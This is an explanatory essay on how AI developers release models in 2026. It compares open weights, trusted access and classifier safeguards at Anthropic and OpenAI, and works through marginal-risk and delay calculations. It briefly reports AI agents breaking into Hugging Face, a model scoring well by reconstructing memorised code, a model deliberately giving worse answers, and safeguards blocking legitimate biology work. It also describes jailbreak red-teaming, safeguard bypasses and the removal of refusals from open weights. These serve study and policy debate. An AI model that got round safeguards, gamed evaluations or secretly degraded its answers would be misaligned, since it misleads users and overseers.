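# Openness and centralised control in decisions about releasing AI systems

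## What is being decided and which values are at stake

An organisation that has built an AI system must decide who else may use it. Releasing a system means making it available to people outside the developer. The developer can publish it for anyone to copy, offer it through a website or limit it to a short list of partners. Wide access spreads the system's benefits and the power that comes with it, but the developer gives up control over what people do with it. Restricted access leaves that control with a few companies or government agencies. Developers, governments and researchers have disagreed for years about how to balance these concerns. The disagreement sharpened in 2026, when AI models became very good at breaking into software.

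On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious security flaws within a few weeks, nearly all without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. The model also combined several flaws in the kernel of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

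A model that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them. Releasing it to everyone at once would give it to criminals who hold hospitals to ransom on the same day as the people who maintain hospital software. Anthropic instead gave its model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws, and expected their head start to be short.

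A week later OpenAI gave a different answer. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company extended a verification programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and objected to any attempt to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The two companies' policies differed less than this suggests, because OpenAI also released its most permissive model, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Anthropic picked organisations, while OpenAI relied on identity checks and stated criteria that it hopes to automate, so that a lone defender might qualify without anyone at OpenAI choosing them. The companies also had different models, so neither policy shows what that company would have done with the other's model.

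### Weights, safeguards and jailbreaks

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training has set. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Mythos Preview is a closed model: Anthropic controls the weights, and others can use the model only by sending requests to a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Many people call such models "open source", but this overstates their openness, because the developer usually withholds the training data and much of the code. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without those, but anyone who wants to adapt a model to a new purpose mainly needs the weights.

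A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but once they are published, nobody can recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight risk. The paper comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself, so the two organisations have no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

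Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use. Some are in the weights, because training can teach a model to refuse, and others surround the model, such as filters and account monitoring. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, with different surrounding safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for everyone. Separate AI systems, which Anthropic calls classifiers, watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and went only to vetted users, an arrangement known as trusted access. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered a handover, and acknowledged that the classifiers also caught harmless requests. According to Help Net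 Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the November versions keep the same split, and in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal ones. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule them out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

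That plan depends on requests passing through machines that Anthropic or its partners can monitor. Once the weights are public, people can run the model without the surrounding filters or the developer's monitoring. The refusals are still in the weights, but a user can train them away, and Tse and colleagues note that one such altered copy can then spread to many people. They add that running and retraining the largest, most capable models takes a great deal of computing power and skill, so for now the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

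### Four things called openness

People use the word "open" for at least four things, and a release can have any one of them without the others. The simplest is access to use a system, where anyone, or nearly anyone, can send it requests, as with Fable 5. Access to the weights also lets people run the model on their own machines, keep sensitive data on their own premises and adapt the model to a language its developer has neglected. Openness about how decisions are made lets outsiders learn what a developer decided and why. Anthropic offered some of this with Mythos Preview when it named its partners, gave its reasons and promised a public report within 90 days, while restricting access to the model. A share in making the decisions lets people outside the company change the outcome, for example through a regulator or a citizens' assembly.

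Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that people can do much with them. *When Openness Fails* (2025) gives the example of a model whose licence permits modification but whose retraining needs more computing power than most individuals could afford. Participants in the discussions behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) similarly complained that weights alone often didn't provide meaningful access when data and computing power stayed closed or people lacked the skills to use them.

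The word "democratisation" is even more confusing. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examines research papers that have democratisation as an explicit theme. Of these, 59% do not state how democratisation would happen and 75% do not state its goal. Where they give a goal, it is mostly easier access and use.

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of the term. Democratising use makes AI easier for many people to use. Democratising development helps more people take part in building it, through shared models, computing power or training. Democratising profits distributes the money AI makes more widely, and under one proposal they describe, firms would bind themselves in advance to donate part of any profits above, for example, 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance spreads influence over decisions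 about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

People can use an AI model without having any say in how it is governed. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, let anyone download and modify that model, but gave nobody outside the company a say in whether to release it. The company's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, warned against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues observe that Mostaque was defending the decision to publish, not saying who should make such a high-stakes decision or how. More commonly, a company hosts a chatbot that may have users in every country, none of whom decides which requests it refuses or when the company withdraws it.

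The public can also benefit from an AI system without having direct access to it. Few people beyond pharmaceutical researchers gain much from direct access to an AI tool for discovering drugs, and others could use it to look for poisons. Seger and colleagues suggest that a small group could run the tool under controls while the resulting medicines go to anyone who needs them.

From cases like these they conclude that governance takes precedence over use, development and profits. They argue that access to AI can do good or harm, so it is not good in itself. In their view, whether more access is desirable depends on the interests and values of the people it will affect, and democratic processes are the legitimate way to find out what those people want and to weigh it. If the public would choose a restriction, as it does with some medicines, the restriction is the democratic outcome. They add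 that anyone who only means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratisation".

The argument about the word is persuasive, but acting on it requires a defined public and a decision procedure, and both are hard to establish. Seger and colleagues concede that national institutions have no authority beyond their borders and that open consultations hear only from people who choose to take part. They see more promise in assemblies chosen by lot to mirror the affected population, with experts available to advise them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) points to first steps by companies, such as Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. But a developer that expects rivals to match its model soon may feel unable to wait for an assembly to meet, and Anthropic was in that position in April.

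### Control by a developer and control by a state

Restriction always puts control in somebody's hands, and it matters whose. A developer that restricts a model sets the terms for its own product and can change them when it likes. A state can overrule every developer within its reach, including one that would prefer to release. On the first kind of control, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* carries a remark by the journalist Kelsey Piper that "a private company now has incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" for almost every well-known software project. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's own makers do not yet know about.)

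An example of the second kind came in June. Anthropic had decided to make Fable 5 available to everyone, but three days after the launch it suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the US government had issued an export control directive against them. According to notices accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. The directive could work because the models were closed, so Anthropic could cut off access and the government could order it to do so. If the weights had been public, neither could have withdrawn the models.

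Control of either kind also depends on keeping the weights secure. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, but those weights leaked about a week later, according to Seger and colleagues.

### Four values

Four values recur in arguments about release, and each puts a different question to the developer.

Democratised access concerns whether a small hospital or a volunteer programmer can get the system as easily as a bank can, and at what price. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, who wanted to help everyone who needs cyber defence and "not just reserve it for the Fortune 50". Anthropic accepts the force of this argument. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would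 probably need such tools, but that the safeguards for a general release did not yet exist. It had first given access to about fifty organisations.

Empowerment is people's ability to pursue their own aims with AI, with wide latitude in how they use it. Access alone does not guarantee it. For example, a biologist could open Fable 5 on launch day and find that most biology questions went to a weaker model. Every refusal of a legitimate request reduces empowerment, including the refusals that safeguards produce by mistake.

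Resilience is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm when dangerous capabilities spread. The focus is on the hospitals, power grids and software that have to withstand attack, rather than on the model. A release supports resilience when defenders get time and tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. Resilience can therefore be a reason for early release or for delay, depending on whom a release would reach first.

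Safety means that the release itself does not lead to serious harm, whether because someone misuses the system or because the system acts in ways its developer did not intend. The developer has to consider how well the safeguards hold, whether it would notice abuse and whether it could withdraw the system. It should count only the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Safety is easily confused with resilience. A classifier on Fable 5 improves safety by making an attack with that model less likely, while repairing a flaw in OpenBSD improves resilience by protecting its users from attacks through that flaw, whichever model the attacker uses.

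The table compares three ways of releasing a single model about as capable as Mythos 5. The ratings are rough judgements, and the open-weight row is hypothetical.

| How the model is released | Democratised access | Empowerment | Resilience | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To selected organisations, with few blocks (as with Mythos 5) | Low | High for those on the list, nil for others | Good while the head start lasts | High, if the weights stay secure |
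| To everyone, with blocks (as with Fable 5) | High | Wide, but poor in security and biology | Modest: most defenders lack the strongest tools | Fairly high, if the safeguards hold |
| As open weights | High for those with the hardware | Highest: nobody can block a use | Disputed: defenders and attackers start together | Low: no recall, and users can remove safeguards |

In June, Anthropic used selected and general release side by side, which works better than either alone. But someone has to decide which members of the public get the unblocked version.

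### OpenAI's principles as a worked text

OpenAI set out its own account of these values in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April. *Our principles* begins with a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, prefers decentralised power and lists five principles for getting there.

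Under "Democratization", Altman promises to resist the concentration of power. He says everyone should have access to AI, and key decisions about it should be made through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". "Empowerment" promises users "very broad latitude", but Altman adds a duty to minimise harm, which will mean "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and loosening constraints as evidence comes in. "Universal prosperity" covers cheap, plentiful AI and possibly new economic models to share the gains. Under "Resilience", Altman admits that no laboratory can secure a good future alone. His examples are countermeasures that work against any pathogen and the rapid use of AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Under "Adaptability", he reserves the right to change the other positions and promises to be open about when, how and why, though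 a published explanation does not by itself restrict the next decision.

Safety has no separate heading in the April text. It appears as a condition on empowerment and again under resilience, where Altman says that OpenAI must also build safe systems and work on technical alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. OpenAI's 2018 charter had a section on "Long-term safety". heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from long-term risk towards present social and economic questions, perhaps under political pressure. The concern about power is older than the April text. In the charter, OpenAI had already promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) it wanted both access to advanced AI and its governance to be widely shared.

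Altman's example of adaptability describes the conflict most directly relevant to release. Altman writes that there may be periods when OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". For example, a security researcher might ask a model that finds software flaws to write a working attack, to prove that a flaw is serious. Latitude for users is a reason to let the model do it. If the software's maintainers have not yet repaired the flaw, resilience is a reason to refuse until they have. The caution clause already favours refusal in single cases like this one. The trade-off sentence goes further, because it covers whole periods in which everyone has less latitude.

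Altman does not say what evidence would begin or end such a period, or who would declare it. His "we" here means OpenAI. Restricting what the public may do with the technology, for the public's protection, looks like the kind of key decision that the first principle says laboratories should not make alone. The first principle also contains the conflict that Seger and colleagues identified, because if democratic processes chose to restrict a model, not everyone could have access to it.

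The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* raises a different objection. Altman's alternative to concentrated power is to equip users with powerful AI, and he doesn't mention competing providers, so OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still present itself as a force for decentralisation. That was a fair reading in April, but by 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and the company said that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Their case for empowerment also changed. In April, empowerment had mostly meant freedom for individual users, and the reasons for limits concerned harm and resilience. In November, they called human empowerment the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

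## Release options and the control each one leaves

People used to describe release as a choice between publishing a model and keeping it private. In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed a middle course called structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own machines and lets other people use it on terms the developer sets. In 2023 Irene Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient that runs from systems only the developer can use, through staged release and hosted services, to downloadable weights and full openness. Most frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, now fall somewhere between the two ends.

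The gradient describes what a developer makes available, which may differ from what people can use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability, and utility (how well the system serves a person's purpose). It reports that, at early 2025 prices, the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, cost at least $200,000 before servers and electricity, while anyone could send requests to a hosted copy for $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. For a small charity, a closed model with a good website may therefore be more accessible than an open one it can't afford to run. A simple chat window also makes a model easier for people with harmful aims and little technical skill to use.

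After releasing a model, a developer may keep up to four powers: to monitor its use, update it or its safeguards, revoke access, and exclude particular people. Solaiman and colleagues note that a company hosting a model can limit how many requests each user makes and can block anyone at any time. The drawbacks for customers are that the company can change the model without notice and that they have to send it their data.

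### Internal use and named partners

When only the developer's own staff use a model, the developer holds all four powers and nobody else has any. Outside researchers can test the model only if the developer invites them. In August 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in its own risk framework. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

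OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, first to a limited set of organisations in its security programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI promised access to paying ChatGPT customers within days and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. This is staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps with checks between them. Astra went through several of the release options in about a month.

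Choosing partners by name, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, lets a developer know each organisation and sign a contract with it. The developer still may not know who is using the system. Anthropic has found attackers using credentials stolen from its business customers, and it says this misuse is hard to spot without monitoring the traffic. Partners lose little under this arrangement, but organisations with the same need that nobody thought to invite are left out and have no way to apply.

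### Verified users: Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's security programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, takes applications. In April, OpenAI added tiers to it, with stricter identity checks unlocking more powerful tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the tiers with a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. A user asked for a working attack, which a defender might want to check that a repair works. The standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refused when the user asked it to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less, built the tool and tested it on a local server.

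In August OpenAI renamed the tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI runs filters around its models and also trains the models to refuse some requests. Blue lifts the filters on certain models but keeps the trained refusals, and Red adds models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0%.

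Blue makes almost no difference to this kind of work, because nearly all the refusals come from the model itself. It may still help a great deal with reviewing code or analysing malware, which the test didn't cover. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber reached only 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders face high refusal rates from several companies' models.

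An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, register a physical security key and pass an identity check. OpenAI can still refuse someone who meets these requirements. Approved users get the standard safeguards unless they or an administrator turns Daybreak on. They may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

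OpenAI offers Red only to approved organisations, so individuals can't apply. This matters more with each new model, because Blue no longer loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's strongest models. Under Blue, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol behave as they do for the general public, and even Red users need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says it is working on extending looser treatment of Astra to Blue. In April the company had objected to anyone centrally deciding who may defend themselves, but by late 2026 individual defenders could get looser safeguards only on its less capable models.

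There are few checks on OpenAI's power to exclude people. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI tells applicants who fail verification that they can't retry or appeal, and that its support staff can't overrule or explain the result. The company also removed Blue access from some individuals after discovering a fault in its own verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current requirements, but didn't promise to restore their access.

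Checking people's identities doesn't control what the models do. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards can cause harm through misalignment as well as misuse. It urges Daybreak customers to use a setting that reviews risky actions before the model carries them out. In August the company was still investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

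### General access: Claude Fable 5

Verifying the hundreds of millions of people who use a general product would be a heavy burden, so the developer has to judge requests more than people. Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 and the model's output. Anthropic trains the classifiers to sort security work into four categories.

Anthropic aims to block all work in the most dangerous category, which covers ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems and other work that helps attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as writing exploits and breaking into a client's systems to test their defences, until it has better ways to limit this to people it trusts. Lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, often gets through, though Anthropic still blocks a large fraction. It intends to allow debugging, repairing known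 flaws and analysing logs.

Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but let it find those they would catch. The filter therefore depends on marginal risk, and what it blocks should change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

The classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that it believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the "safety margin" and describes Fable's as much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also makes jailbreaks less useful, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually gets only a harmless answer. When researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards in June, Anthropic judged that they had obtained only harmless material of this kind. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks their technique more than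 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding more often.

When a request is blocked, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Some of the limits were invisible at first. VPN Central's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* relays a report in The Verge that Anthropic apologised for the hidden limits and promised to make them visible. In *Behold Mythos!*, the education company DeepLearning.AI reported that Fable also gave deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. A hidden limit harms a researcher more than a refusal does, because the researcher may mistake a poor answer for the model's best.

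Biologists lost the most, because Anthropic chose to block almost all their questions at launch instead of delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these blocks by about 85%, mostly on health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. To show why such requests are hard to classify, the company gave the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that receives only the request can't easily tell whether it comes from a chemist repeating that work or from someone planning to poison people.

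### Keeping the logs

Checking requests one at a time misses an attacker who spreads the work over many conversations and accounts. Anthropic therefore began storing for 30 days the data that businesses send to its strongest models, so that it could look for patterns. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic stored none of their data. It made no difference to consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow.

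OpenAI didn't follow, and in August it previewed a system for monitoring eligible business customers without retaining their data. The next month Anthropic made a partial concession to its customers. Under the plan in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business can keep the logs in its own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems scan them. The warnings go to the business's own staff, and no Anthropic employee has to look at the logs. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with nothing stored.

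Sending the warnings to the customer should work well for a bank whose employee has lost a password. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker. Anthropic could still withdraw the model from such a customer, but it may know less about when to do so. The change suggests that competition can weaken a safeguard even when the developer has called it essential.

### GPT-5.6's layered checks

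OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026, at first only to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes how OpenAI checks requests and answers. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse prohibited hacking requests, even when a user disguises their purpose. If the model starts to answer, classifiers check the text for cyber and biological misuse as the model produces it. In higher-risk cases, a suspicious passage can pause the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews the whole conversation. If the larger model judges the answer disallowed, the user never receives it.

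A flag can also lead OpenAI to review the account's other conversations, which helps distinguish an attacker who keeps trying from a professional whose single request looked alarming. Fable sends a blocked request to a weaker model, while GPT-5.6 withholds the answer. Both companies rely on reviewing multiple conversations to catch what the immediate checks miss.

OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes block or slow legitimate work, particularly in security, where attack and defence can look alike at the start. The preview was partly a test of whether legitimate users could still finish their work.

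### How hard the companies tested

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on A100 chips, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 (about 80 years on a single chip). OpenAI says the testing was more intensive than for any earlier release, involved outside experts, and continues after launch. But computing time doesn't measure how many jailbreaks remain.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* counts thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff. The 1,000-hour search for universal jailbreaks involved about 100,000 attempts, according to SC Media, and found only two narrower jailbreaks, each of which worked on a particular task. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against Fable for up to 400 turns at a time and let it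 rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous leading model.

Most of the tasks in that automated test were simple, and Anthropic says they don't represent real attacks. The results show that Fable is much harder to misuse than its predecessor, but they don't rule out misuse by a well-funded group with months to try.

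### Access with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, such as a hospital's own discharge letters, so that it does a particular job better. A developer can offer this as a service and keep the weights. The customer uploads the examples, and the developer trains and hosts the altered version. Solaiman and colleagues say that fine-tuning benefits users but also makes harmful behaviour easier to produce.

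The developer keeps all four powers here, but it must check the training examples as well as the requests, because further training can weaken the refusals the model learned earlier. Each customer has a different version, so an improvement to the original model doesn't reach that customer until somebody repeats the training. Customers lose some privacy, since their examples may be more sensitive than their requests. They also depend on the developer to keep the original model available.

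### Open weights and full open source

With published weights, users can keep their data on their own machines and count on the same version working next year, but they have to pay for the hardware and run the model themselves. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability a month later, it can only publish a replacement and ask people to switch, because the old files keep working without any connection to the developer.

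Users can also run the model without its safeguards, since the filters stay on the company's servers and further training can undo the refusals. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel say in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that removing refusals takes little expertise or money, although Tse and colleagues consider it costly for the very largest models. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of model versions with the refusals removed.

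Researchers have tried to make published models harder to alter. Some have designed training methods meant to preserve refusals when a user retrains the model. Others have tried "machine unlearning", which aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Critics say these methods damage useful abilities or are too easy to get round, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, who think it is far too early to dismiss them.

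Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts on risky biology and trained several small models on what remained. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier protections, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the dangerous information when the researchers included it in the request, as a search tool could. The method will probably be harder to apply to hacking, because an AI system that is good at programming already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

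Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI assumed that people would remove the safeguards, so it trained the model to perform malicious tasks and measured how dangerous it became. It concluded that gpt-oss posed no greater danger than existing models and released it. Hundreds of altered versions have since appeared. Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI judged itself, without outside oversight, against a baseline that keeps changing. The test still gave OpenAI an estimate of the harm to expect, whereas Petropoulos and colleagues say that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

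Full open source adds the training data, the code and the documentation, so outside researchers can examine what went into the model. The developer has no more control than with open weights and also reveals how it built the model. Anyone with enough computing power could train a new version without the refusals or with the material the developer had filtered out.

The table compares the options by what a developer can do, though it may have promised its customers not to use some of these powers. Under general access, a developer can't always exclude one group without excluding others. The US government's June directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality.

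| Release option | Monitor | Update | Revoke | Exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everyone outside the developer |
| Named partners | Yes, within the contract | Yes | Yes, partner by partner | Everyone not invited |
| Verified users | Yes, with accounts tied to identities | Yes | Yes, account by account | Anyone who fails the checks |
| General access with safeguards | Yes, but less where no logs are kept | Yes | Yes | Weakly: a blocked user can open a new account |
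| Fine-tuning through the developer | Yes, including the training examples | Yes, but altered versions need retraining | Yes | Yes, if the developer checks identities |
| Open weights | No | Only by publishing a new version | No | No, apart from licence terms |
| Full open source | No | Only by publishing a new version | No | No, and others can rebuild the model |

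## What holding a model back achieves, and for how long

A developer that keeps a model closed can refuse to help an attacker, but this prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. If a freely downloadable model would be just as useful to the attacker, refusing mainly affects the legitimate users who are also turned away.

### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of a release. An analyst has to apply them separately to each kind of misuse, because a label like "cyber risk" covers several different threats. One worked example is the use of AI to find flaws in software.

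1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
2. Establish the existing risk. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one breaks it, and free attack kits such as Metasploit.
3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw isn't enough to get in.
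4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the new risk. Language models were already extending the reach of a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

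"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities. It found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people with no special skill produce pictures of a particular person, often on a phone, and plausible defences looked weak. Nobody can recall open weights in either case, so that alone can't explain why the two findings differ.

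The low rating for software flaws depended on the assumptions in step six. By April 2026 models had improved enough to put the last of those assumptions in doubt, and a developer could no longer rely on the 2024 answer. The method is still useful because it shows which part of the old analysis needs redoing. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They said these six were insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

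A capability score helps with step four but not with the other steps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from each. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. Nobody can tell from these scores how many attackers would succeed with the better model and fail with the other, or whether the weaker one is already enough for the attacks most criminals attempt. CAISI also ran the closed models without the filters used in their public versions, so the scores measure the models' abilities, not what a member of the public could get out of them.

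Test scores can also exaggerate a model's ability. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. An attacker who used the model on a company's private software would probably do worse, because the model couldn't have memorised that code.

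The result of a marginal risk assessment depends heavily on what the release is compared with. A language model that describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on public websites. Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing open release with both closed release and older tools, and warn against assuming that closed release is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

They say their method can't decide a release by itself. It can't weigh risks against benefits, leaves out what people lose when a developer doesn't release, and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. A simple calculation can at least put the risks and the lost benefits on the same scale.

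### A simple model of delay

The following illustrative calculation uses invented numbers. A developer is considering holding an AI model back for D months before releasing it to everyone. H is the harm per month that people would cause by misusing the model, and m is the share of that harm that they could not already cause with other tools. B is the benefit per month that the public would go without. V(D) is the later harm avoided because defenders used the D months to make repairs.

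Net gain from the delay = D(mH − B) + V(D)

The product mH is the marginal risk per month. As long as it exceeds B, each month of delay is worthwhile even if defenders do nothing with the time.

Once freely downloadable models catch up, after a lag of L months, anyone the developer turns away can download something equivalent, so m falls to about zero. Each further month of delay still loses B but prevents almost no harm. For a delay of D months, where D is greater than L, the net gain is therefore L × mH − D × B + V(D).

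Take H = 10, B = 4 and L = 5, and suppose for now that defenders achieve nothing, so V = 0.

| Length of delay | Net gain if m = 0.8 | Net gain if m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 | −2 |
| 5 months | 20 | −5 |
| 8 months | 8 | −17 |
| 10 months | 0 | −25 |

With m at 0.8, the best delay is as long as the lag. Delaying three months longer reduces the gain from 20 to 8, and a ten-month delay gains nothing. With m at 0.3, delay produces a net loss from the start, and a five-month delay is worthwhile only if V exceeds 5. The break-even point is m = 0.4, where the harm prevented each month equals the benefit forgone. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one of them thinks existing tools already account for most of the harm.

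V is hard to estimate because, after a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 experiment with the Firefox browser. The researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Only installed fixes should count towards V, and a fix that is public but not installed can show attackers where to look.

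A developer can also improve the result by giving the model to defenders first. This reduces B, because some of the benefit arrives anyway, and increases V.

The most serious omission is rare catastrophe. Suppose a release adds a 1% chance each month of a disaster that does 2,000 units of harm on the same scale. The average harm is 20 a month, five times the benefit in the example, yet in almost nine years out of ten nothing would happen. A developer that estimated H from ordinary months would miss this risk. Even a correct average may be a poor guide if people can't recover from the disaster.

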